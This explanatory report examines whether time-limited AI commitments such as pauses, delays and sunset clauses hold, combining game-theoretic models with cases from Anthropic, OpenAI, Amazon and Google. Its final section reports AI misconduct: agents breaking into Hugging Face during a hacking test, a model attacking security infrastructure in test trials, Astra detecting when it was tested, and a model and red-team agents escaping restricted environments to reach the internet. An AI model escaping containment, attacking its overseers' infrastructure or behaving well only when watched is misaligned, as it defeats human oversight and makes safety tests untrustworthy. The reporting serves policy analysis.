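# Time-limited commitments and sunset clauses in AI governance: whether they hold, and what makes them credible

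## What a time-limited commitment is, and when it counts as credible

A time-limited commitment is a promise or rule to hold something back until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. In AI, this may apply to computing power or to a model's training, release or use. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the initial stage of training, "by at least six weeks", from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic would know if it started in December, because no outsider saw the original November date and none will see when training begins.

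A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the party to keep it even when doing so requires a sacrifice. Sincerity isn't enough, because sincere people change their minds under pressure. A record of kept promises isn't enough either if keeping them never required a sacrifice.

Legislatures make time-limited commitments by writing a sunset clause, which ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. By the mid-1770s, most American colonial legislatures already had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws, as the legal scholar Jacob Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A moratorium is a temporary ban on an activity, whoever imposes it.

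Who can undo a commitment depends largely on who made it. A company can reverse its own decision at a meeting. Congress can end a law early only by passing another, and this would also apply to a draft federal AI bill with a three-year term. States that sign a treaty have no legislature above them, so each depends on seeing what the others do. Proposed AI treaties face this problem, including some with a compute cap (an upper limit on the computing power used to train a model). Anthropic faced it too when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said that such a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed.

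Commitments also differ in how they end. The examples below involve frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The legal waiting period is one of Amodei's proposals for a federal law, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The other examples are companies' own statements.

| How it ends | AI example | Who makes it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
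| Fixed date | No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research in the 14 days after its training | Company (Anthropic) | Tech Trenches |
| Date with possible renewal | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Legislature (proposal only) | Diario TI |
| Condition | No general release of some newer models until the filters against misuse improve | Company (Anthropic) | Tech Trenches |
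| No stated end | A declaration that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it | Company (OpenAI) | Tech Trenches |

The hold on releases depends on a relaxation condition, something that has to happen before a limit loosens. A review trigger is weaker because it only requires someone to reconsider a commitment after a certain event or measurement, not to change it.

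A pause becomes a commitment when the company says how long it will hold back or what would make it resume. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Taken alone, such a statement describes what a company has done but doesn't commit it to staying paused.

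### Three ways to fail

Temporary measures can go wrong in three ways, and Gersen's history has an example of each. Early exit means dropping a commitment before its end date. Congress passed the first federal bankruptcy act in 1800 for a term of five years and repealed it after three, apparently because many people thought it favoured merchants over farmers. Overstay means extending a temporary measure past its end date, whether or not the reason for it still holds. Japan extended or re-enacted "temporary" adjustment laws for its textile industry for twenty years. Premature lapse means a measure ends on its date although the reason for it remains. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years, expired on schedule despite proposals to make it permanent.

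Anyone can identify an early exit or an overstay by checking the dates, provided that the conduct is visible. Calling a lapse premature requires a judgement about whether the measure should have continued. People who thought the weapons ban useless, for example, saw its end as the sunset clause working properly. Extending a measure past its original end date can be good policy and still break faith with those who accepted it only because it would end.

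Protecting against one failure often makes another more likely. For example, if the renewal default (what happens at the expiry date if nobody acts) is that the law lapses, overstay becomes less likely because supporters of a useless measure have to win a new vote. But opponents of a useful measure can also end it more easily, because, as Gersen points out, blocking a re-enactment takes fewer political resources than repealing a law.

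The length of the term involves a similar trade-off. A short term discourages early repeal, because opponents of a three-year law gain little by fighting to repeal it in the second year. But a short term also brings more expiry dates, and the measure can lapse at any of them. When the sunset is ten years away, Gersen expects interest groups to lobby at first as if the law were permanent.

Anthropic's delay has an extension clause. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying the company "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. The clause lowers the risk that training starts on schedule with the safety work unfinished. But, as Tech Trenches objects, Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a January start is too early.

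### Why the best promise to make may not be the best one to keep

Even if a promise is sincere and everybody agrees on its purpose, the party that made it may do better by breaking it when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Their best-known example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the army's engineers put up the dams. The best policy to announce was no longer the best one to follow once the houses were there. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the flood plain would have prevented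 this.

Patents have the same structure, except that the promise is a reward rather than a refusal. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet few people would seriously propose cancelling patents at that point, because future inventors would expect to lose theirs too. In the paper's main economic application, policymakers who do what looks best in each period end up with higher inflation than if a rule had bound them to stable prices, and unemployment is no lower.

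The two-period version of the model isolates what goes wrong. A policymaker sets policies π₁ and π₂, the public takes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. By period two, x₁ is in the past, so the policymaker treats it as fixed when picking the best π₂. Yet people chose x₁ in the light of what they expected π₂ to be. The policymaker's calculation therefore omits this term, in which X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which the public decides:

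∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision. The bracket is the value to society of a change in that earlier decision, both directly and through later decisions. Choosing afresh gives the best result only if one of the two factors is zero, either because people don't look ahead or because a change in their earlier decision would make no difference to society.

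Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected earlier decisions. The problem arises even though the policymaker in their model weighs the whole future.

A company's promise to delay an AI model fits this pattern when it is partly meant to influence others now, for instance by persuading rivals to slow down too. Once the rivals have slowed down, the promise has served that purpose, and keeping it mostly just holds the company back. Similarly, a legislative majority may offer an end date to win over doubters. Once the law passes, the majority no longer needs the date and would rather be without it. Time inconsistency can therefore lead to early exit in the first case and overstay in the second. It explains premature lapse less well, since a measure can end simply because nobody makes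 the effort to renew it.

The economist Thomas Schelling had described a way out two decades earlier. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) examines how one side in a negotiation convinces the other that it will not give way. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because both know that he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the statement becomes true, because he has changed his own incentives in a way the seller can see.

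Schelling sets the same requirement for a threat, that the person making it must show he would have an incentive to carry it out when the time came. The requirement also applies to a promise to hold back, although Schelling was writing about adversaries and such a promise is friendlier than a threat. He also saw that such devices can fail. The other side may persuade the third party to call off the bet, and a vague commitment lets whoever made it reinterpret the words and retreat without admitting it.

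Reputation can make a commitment credible, as the bet does, but Schelling holds that people can stake their reputation only if others see both the initial position and the final outcome. By Tech Trenches' account, outsiders could see neither in the case of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was delayed, because the company mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. That risk works rather like the house buyer's bet, but it supports the claim that a delay occurred and does much less to fix its end date. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, also asked for visibility when he told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". The usual way to provide that visibility is an independent check, meaning verification by someone the committed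 party does not control.

### Why set an end date at all

The most practical reason for a time limit is that people agree more readily to temporary measures. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Diario TI reports that he presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Someone with those views can still accept a six-week delay.

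Gersen expresses this as a sum. If a law brings a group a benefit v every year, and the group values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ) to it. A temporary law is worth only the first few terms of v + δv + δ²v + … . If δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10v and a three-year law is worth 2.71v. The same calculation applies to a group that expects to lose v a year, so it has about a quarter as much at stake in the three-year law as in the permanent one. But the calculation assumes that the law will end on schedule. The more likely an extension seems, the closer the stakes are to those of a permanent law, so an end date wins over only those opponents who believe it will hold.

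Another reason for a time limit is that legislators who must decide again in three years will know at least as much then as they do now. Gersen compares the arrangement to venture capital, where investors pay in stages and can stop at each one. He adds that companies often know more than the lawmakers they lobby, and a company that expects to need their votes at the next renewal has a reason not to mislead them.

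The oldest argument for an end date is that it forces lawmakers to reconsider a measure. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that Congress would have to deliberate again and vote in front of its constituents, and that the opposition would have an occasion to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Renewal debates may be perfunctory, and legislators may give a bill less thought because it is temporary.

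Experience gives these doubts some support. After 1976, half of the American states passed general sunset laws that required periodic reviews of agencies, but the idea soon fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar whom Gersen quotes, thought the laws had removed only trivial regulations that legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Kysar (2011) argues more broadly that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The state laws dealt mostly with established agencies, though, and there was less left to learn about those than there is about a new technology.

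### Two opposite fears

Some people fear that temporary controls become permanent. Elbridge Gerry gave a constitutional reason for this fear in the first US Congress, during a debate on import duties. He argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal. A sunset clause removes that veto, but it can't remove the ratchet effect, which is the tendency of a temporary measure to leave behind rules, budgets or interests that make it unlikely things will fully return to how they were. For example, an agency set up to run a three-year licensing scheme will have staff and a budget in its third year, and the companies it licensed may like being protected from new competitors.

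Others fear that protections vanish once attention has moved on. A law passed after a frightening incident comes up for renewal when the public has lost interest but the companies it restrains have not. Gersen sees the same fading of alarm as an advantage. He argues that people tend to overestimate new and vivid risks, and that an end date lets the overreaction die down before anyone makes the law permanent. He concedes that the bias can also run the other way, so that people demand too little action before a risk materialises.

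Which fear should carry more weight depends on how likely the original decision was to be right. Gersen favours an end date when lawmakers' first decision is probably wrong. If it is probably right, an end date makes them legislate again and gives opponents another chance to defeat the measure, while adding little knowledge. People disagree about which situation applies to AI. Someone who expects models to grow more dangerous as they grow more capable will think the case for a limit is stronger on its last day than on its first, and will fear that it will lapse through inaction. Someone who thinks today's alarm is exaggerated will want the limit to end unless its defenders can make the case again.

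## Why a promise to wait may break before its date

In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government could break its promise without anyone retaliating. But when AI developers agree with each other to wait, each can respond to a breach by resuming its own work. Whether that threat deters a breach depends largely on when the agreement ends and how long a breach can stay hidden.

### Two developers and a monthly choice

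Suppose developers A and B have agreed to stop training larger models. Every month, each chooses to hold back or resume without knowing what the other will do that month. The table shows how much the month is worth to each developer, in arbitrary units, with A's value first.

| | B holds | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A resumes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both would rather hold together than race, since racing is dangerous and expensive. But whatever B does, A gets more that month by resuming (5 instead of 3 if B holds, and 1 instead of 0 if B resumes). The same is true for B, so if they had to choose only once, both would resume. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe a similar bind, with companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

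The choice looks different when it comes up every month. Say that each developer holds for as long as the other has held, and resumes for good after any breach. Let d, the discount factor, be what a unit next month is worth today. A developer that always holds gets 3 a month, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 5 now and 1 in every later month, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding pays if

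3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A breach gains 2 units once and then loses 2 units every month after that, so it is worthwhile only for a developer that values next month less than half as much as this one. Few companies are normally that impatient, though one about to run out of money might be.

All this assumes that the threat to resume is believable. Once B has broken the agreement, A must prefer racing (1) to holding alone (0). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and describes a case where the leading country lacks this preference. If a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters its rival. The threat becomes believable only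 after about six months, when safety research has made a race easier to survive. A government convinced that a race would be fatal therefore has the least believable threat to join one.

### What a known last month does

Suppose the agreement ends in six months, and both developers will resume then anyway. In month six, neither has a reason to keep waiting, because there is no later month of cooperation to lose. Both therefore resume in month six, as they would if they chose only once.

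In month five, each developer knows that the other will resume in month six whatever happens. Holding in month five can't secure cooperation in month six, so both resume in month five too. The same argument applies to month four, and so on back to month one. The agreement collapses on its first day, even though each developer would get 18 units before discounting from six months of holding and only 6 from six months of racing. Making the term longer doesn't help, and neither does patience, because the argument doesn't depend on d.

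The unravelling argument works backward from a known last month, so it doesn't apply if nobody knows which month is the last. Let q be the chance that the commitment continues for another month. A developer that breaks the agreement loses future cooperation only if there would have been any, so d × q replaces d, and keeping the agreement is worthwhile if dq ≥ 0.5. If d = 0.95 and q = 5/6, the expected length is six months and dq is about 0.79, so the agreement holds, whereas a fixed six-month term unravelled. A relaxation condition can create this kind of uncertainty, as long as the parties can't tell far in advance when it will be met. But at d = 0.95, a pause isn't worth keeping if its chance of continuing for another month is below about 53%.

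People often cooperate in games with a known end, and doing so can be rational. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson explained why in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). Each player only has to suspect that the other might be a reciprocator, someone who cooperates at first and then copies their opponent's last move. An ordinary player then has something to gain by cooperating for a while.

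With two months left, A thinks there is a chance p that B is a reciprocator; otherwise B will resume in both months. If A holds now and resumes next month, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 from a reciprocator and 0 + 1 = 1 from an ordinary rival. If A resumes at once, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 or 1 + 1 = 2. Ignoring discounting, holding is better when 8p + (1 − p) ≥ 6p + 2(1 − p), which means p must be at least one third. With many months left, a much smaller p is enough, because A can gain more from continued cooperation. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. A five-year pause could therefore hold for most of its term and fail near the end, while a pause of a few months might be short enough to fail from the start.

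Another reason to doubt the unravelling is that in the model, a party that cheats benefits within the month, while training a frontier AI system takes longer. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after about month 32 can't catch up with the paused leader before the pause ends, though it might still want a head start.

Unravelling is also a risk only when promises are exchanged. Anthropic's six-week delay was not part of an exchange, since the company asked for nothing in return. By contrast, Tech Trenches describes the company's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, as applying only if every rival slowed down too, and dismisses it, arguing that one of them never would.

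### Breaches that stay hidden

So far, each developer has found out about a breach within a month. Suppose instead that it takes k months. The cheat collects 5 in each of those months and 1 in every month afterwards, and holding pays if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏ/(1 − d)

This simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 0.5. The agreement can survive a detection delay of up to 13 months at d = 0.95, but only six months at d = 0.9.

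Those figures are for an agreement that continues indefinitely. If it may end in any month, dq again replaces d, and the pause with an expected length of six months can tolerate a detection delay of only two months. So an uncertain end prevents unravelling but makes fast detection much more important. Evaluators working inside each company are one way to speed up detection.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states can quit an agreement based on verification very suddenly, but that if the others detect a defection, they can quit just as suddenly, so the defector has little time to build a lead.

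Detection doesn't need to be certain either. Gan calculates that, at the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. The payoffs in the table above make cheating more tempting, so the same formula requires a 50% chance. Both figures are the minimum needed to deter a rival that calculates correctly. At Gan's minimum, a rival that cheats anyway has about a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

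### More rivals, closer rivals and rising stakes

An agreement is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose that each member has a one-in-ten chance every month of dropping out for reasons of its own, such as a cash crisis or a new chief executive, and that any departure ends the agreement. With two members, q is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With seven, q is 0.48, and at d = 0.95 even a member that would have liked to stay no longer benefits from holding. The others could continue if the member that left were too far behind to matter, but they could not easily promise to do so in a close race.

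A company outside the agreement can also set off the collapse. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, points to a rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 that lets it relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. The rule resembles the threat in the model, except that the competitor needn't have promised anything.

The gap between rivals also matters. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and there is less to pick up as it gets closer. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, relying on its own research alone, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This makes agreements harder to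 sustain among the leading American companies, which are close to one another. But those companies, unlike countries, share a legislature that could bind them all.

The reward for cheating may also grow. 80,000 Hours reasons that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, that competitor might get several months ahead in the same time. In the model, this raises the payoff to a developer that resumes alone, which was 5. If that payoff rises to 11, the discount factor has to be at least (11 − 3)/(11 − 1) = 0.8, and a developer with d = 0.95 will tolerate a detection delay of four months instead of 13.

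Rising stakes weaken an agreement to wait when the payoff from going alone grows faster than the benefit of waiting together. If every number in the table grew by 3% a month, the agreement would instead become easier to sustain, because the cooperation that a party gave up by cheating would be worth more each month.

Gan describes how a promise to wait could break early even when everyone complies. Companies keep installing chips during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. In the main example, the two countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after nearly 19 months, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying until about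 month 32. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and different inputs move these dates a lot. But in every variant where a breach leaves any time to respond, that time is shorter after two years than at the start.

### Voluntary promises with and without penalties

The repeated game assumes that developers look far ahead and calculate, while evolutionary models make the much weaker assumption that developers copy whoever is doing well. Researchers use these models to study which habits spread.

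Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a population of 100 developers who race in pairs for a large prize. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff in each round. Skipping them avoids that loss and makes the developer faster, but it can lead to a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome in their model depends on the probability of disaster. Below one third, the group does best by taking the risk. Above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads on its own. In between, everyone would be better off if all took precautions, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

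Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe. Some refuse, some promise and cheat, and some keep their promise and punish cheats by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. If punishing slows the punisher much less than the cheat, the punishers come to dominate the lower part of the middle zone. At higher levels of risk, developers who are safe without promising anything take over. If punishing slows both sides equally, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution can have similar results, though weaker penalties achieve less in the middle zone.

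They conclude that voluntary promises need such penalties to work, and that punishing everyone who takes risks, including those who never promised not to, makes developers too cautious when the danger is low. A voluntary system avoids this because developers can openly decline to commit. Decliners don't automatically win in the middle zone, because the punishers stop taking precautions when they face someone who won't commit, which is the same threat to resume as in the repeated game.

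This result concerns penalties and doesn't show whether an end date is harmful. The promises cover the whole race, and the punishers learn of a breach after the round in which it happens. The main results also involve only two racers at a time. In an earlier version with more racers, the range of conditions in which safety spreads without help disappeared as the number of racers grew.

### Preparing for the end

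A developer can keep its promise and still undo much of its effect. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that developers who are confident a limit will lapse can spend the wait preparing for a bigger effort afterwards. They can buy chips, collect data and improve their algorithms, none of which a limit on training runs forbids. Governments could extend the limit to cover these preparations, but it would then be harder to enforce. Finke has no data on how much developers would prepare.

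Companies could keep making progress even under a strict pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would make companies use all their compute for serving customers. They could still generate training data early and save it for later, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

Gan's model gives an idea of how large the jump at the end of the pause could be. In the model, compute doubles every six months with diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles every year. Progress that would take 18 months from the first day of the pause takes only about 11 if it begins a year later, so a 12-month pause delays its completion by about five months. The calculation assumes that companies keep installing chips at the usual rate during the pause, which they have good reason to do if they expect it to end on time or can sell the computing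 power to customers. If nothing improved during the pause, including the stock of chips, the delay would be the full 12 months.

A pause does more than delay AI development, because safety research can continue during it. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage of capability by nearly two thirds.

Anthropic's current delay leaves even more room for catching up, because it affects only one stage of the work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Lifland (2026) is much less optimistic in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, suggests that the six weeks delay dangerous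 capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland may be measuring different things, since a model can arrive weeks late while the research behind it hardly slows.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research has a larger effect in these projections, despite being shorter. If the company applied it to every new model while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They say the delays aren't longer because research continues with the previous model, which is only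 slightly worse. Their estimates broadly agree with Lifland's, but both sets come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other.

Preparing for the end date can also lead a developer to break its promise early. The more chips and data it has saved up, the more it would gain by starting before its rival, and the temptation grows as the date approaches. Since these preparations break no rule, the rival has no reason to respond until it is late.

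### How much ground a waiting leader loses

American developers often say that they can't wait because Chinese developers won't. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

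ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in 2026 that American developers could stop for longer than their current lead over China without losing it, because Chinese progress depends partly on theirs. Chinese labs train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. They can also wait for datasets to get cheaper and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't do these things.

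That estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead. Distillation cuts that lead by about half. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce.

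How much of their lead the Americans would lose by waiting depends on what they hold back. If they restricted compute or the use of AI to automate research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so giving up a large share of compute would set them back by less than that share suggests. If they kept developing models but released them six months later, Chinese labs would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all. The delay would allow more time for safety tests before release, but it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models inside the American labs.

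In the two-developer model, a rival that depends on copying gains less by resuming alone, because the other side is producing nothing new to copy. If the payoff from resuming alone falls from 5 to 4, the rival does better by keeping the agreement at any discount factor above one third. At d = 0.95, the agreement can then hold with a detection delay of up to 21 months instead of 13. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, seems to see the same limit to copying. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part because distillation could narrow the gap but would hardly let the company get ahead.

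Chinese labs' dependence on American models may be shrinking. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese labs lose access to both distillation and rented chips. But an American pause would also slow a lab less if it could no longer copy American models. In Gan's model, the wider gap outweighs this effect. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

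Any of these estimates leaves room for a six-week delay, but not for the several years that Lifland believes it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, while the ChinaTalk article argues that the US could start regulating without one.

Better estimates may not change many minds. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that no lead was ever large enough. There is suspicion in China too. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as predicting that no company will slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. If Chinese developers believe this, even a sincere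 American promise gives them no reason to hold back in return.

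## What AI companies' dated promises have shown

Several AI companies have held something back, sometimes while their rivals carried on, so Ma's prediction that no company will slow down is too strong. But the companies have seldom said in advance how long they would wait, and outsiders have had few ways to check.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over four years. In effect, the company would keep that computing power from its products and from training larger models until July 2027.

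OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

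Even someone with full access to OpenAI's records would have had trouble proving a breach at that point. The promise set no schedule, so the company could have given the team very little compute at first and most of it in the fourth year. It also covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not any it bought later. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

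People outside the company could see neither the total nor the team's share. The researchers could compare what they asked for with what they got, but the public found out only after the leaders had left, through people close to the team.

OpenAI's announcement also advertised jobs, and a promise of compute is most useful to a company while it is still recruiting. Once the researchers have arrived, the company can earn more by using the same chips for other work. Kydland and Prescott described this incentive, although nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders reasoned this way.

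### Amazon's one-year halt

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of the facial recognition technology in Rekognition, its image and video analysis service. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 the company extended the ban "until further notice".

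Amazon knew best who its customers were, but others could also check because American police departments have to answer public records requests. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had used such requests in 2018 to learn which departments were using Rekognition.

The halt's scope has been harder to establish than its duration. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop, citing a Justice Department list of AI projects, reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the halt. It said the halt applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition has many other features. By Amazon's account, the one-year halt was still in force after three and a half years. But people who had read in 2020 that the company was barring police from its facial recognition technology might have expected the halt to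 cover the FBI.

Amazon kept the halt in place past its end date, when Congress still hadn't legislated. Doing so also cost Amazon little. IBM had announced two days before Amazon that it was leaving the general facial recognition business, and Microsoft said a day after Amazon that it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Amazon's closest rivals therefore weren't going to take the customers it gave up, though specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI went on selling to police. Police contracts could also only have been a small part of Amazon's revenue. The halt is therefore little evidence of what a company would do if holding back threatened its main product.

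An open-ended promise doesn't necessarily last longer than a dated one. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford recounts how Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after its employees protested against a military project. The promise had no end date, but Google dropped it in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford points out that companies can withdraw from such commitments whenever they want, and may face no consequences unless governments and the public are paying attention.

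### OpenAI's pauses over Astra and after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions four other services. Early tests of Astra, a new model OpenAI was preparing, suggested that it might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

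Over the next three months, OpenAI disclosed four holds. Three concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Disclosed on 18 August, after the pause had ended |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Disclosed on 18 August without an end date; restart announced on 1 September |
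| Reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and internal use of them, after a second incident in September | 11 days, until 1 October | Restart announced on 23 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given | Announced on 28 September |

OpenAI's hold on its largest training run is the clearest example of a commitment, because the company said what it wanted to do before restarting. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), it would first use smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. That is a condition for relaxing the hold, but OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough or name an outsider who would judge it. It said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

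OpenAI was much more precise about when to stop than about when to restart. Under its new monitoring system, staff receive an urgent alert if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. No similar rule governed the restart of the large run.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the run had restarted once the new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reported encouraging tests of Astra. In one, researchers switched off the usual cyber safeguards and gave models very hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack it in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

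These results are weaker evidence than they look. The large run was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that researchers found Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

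OpenAI stopped training again about three weeks after the restart. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

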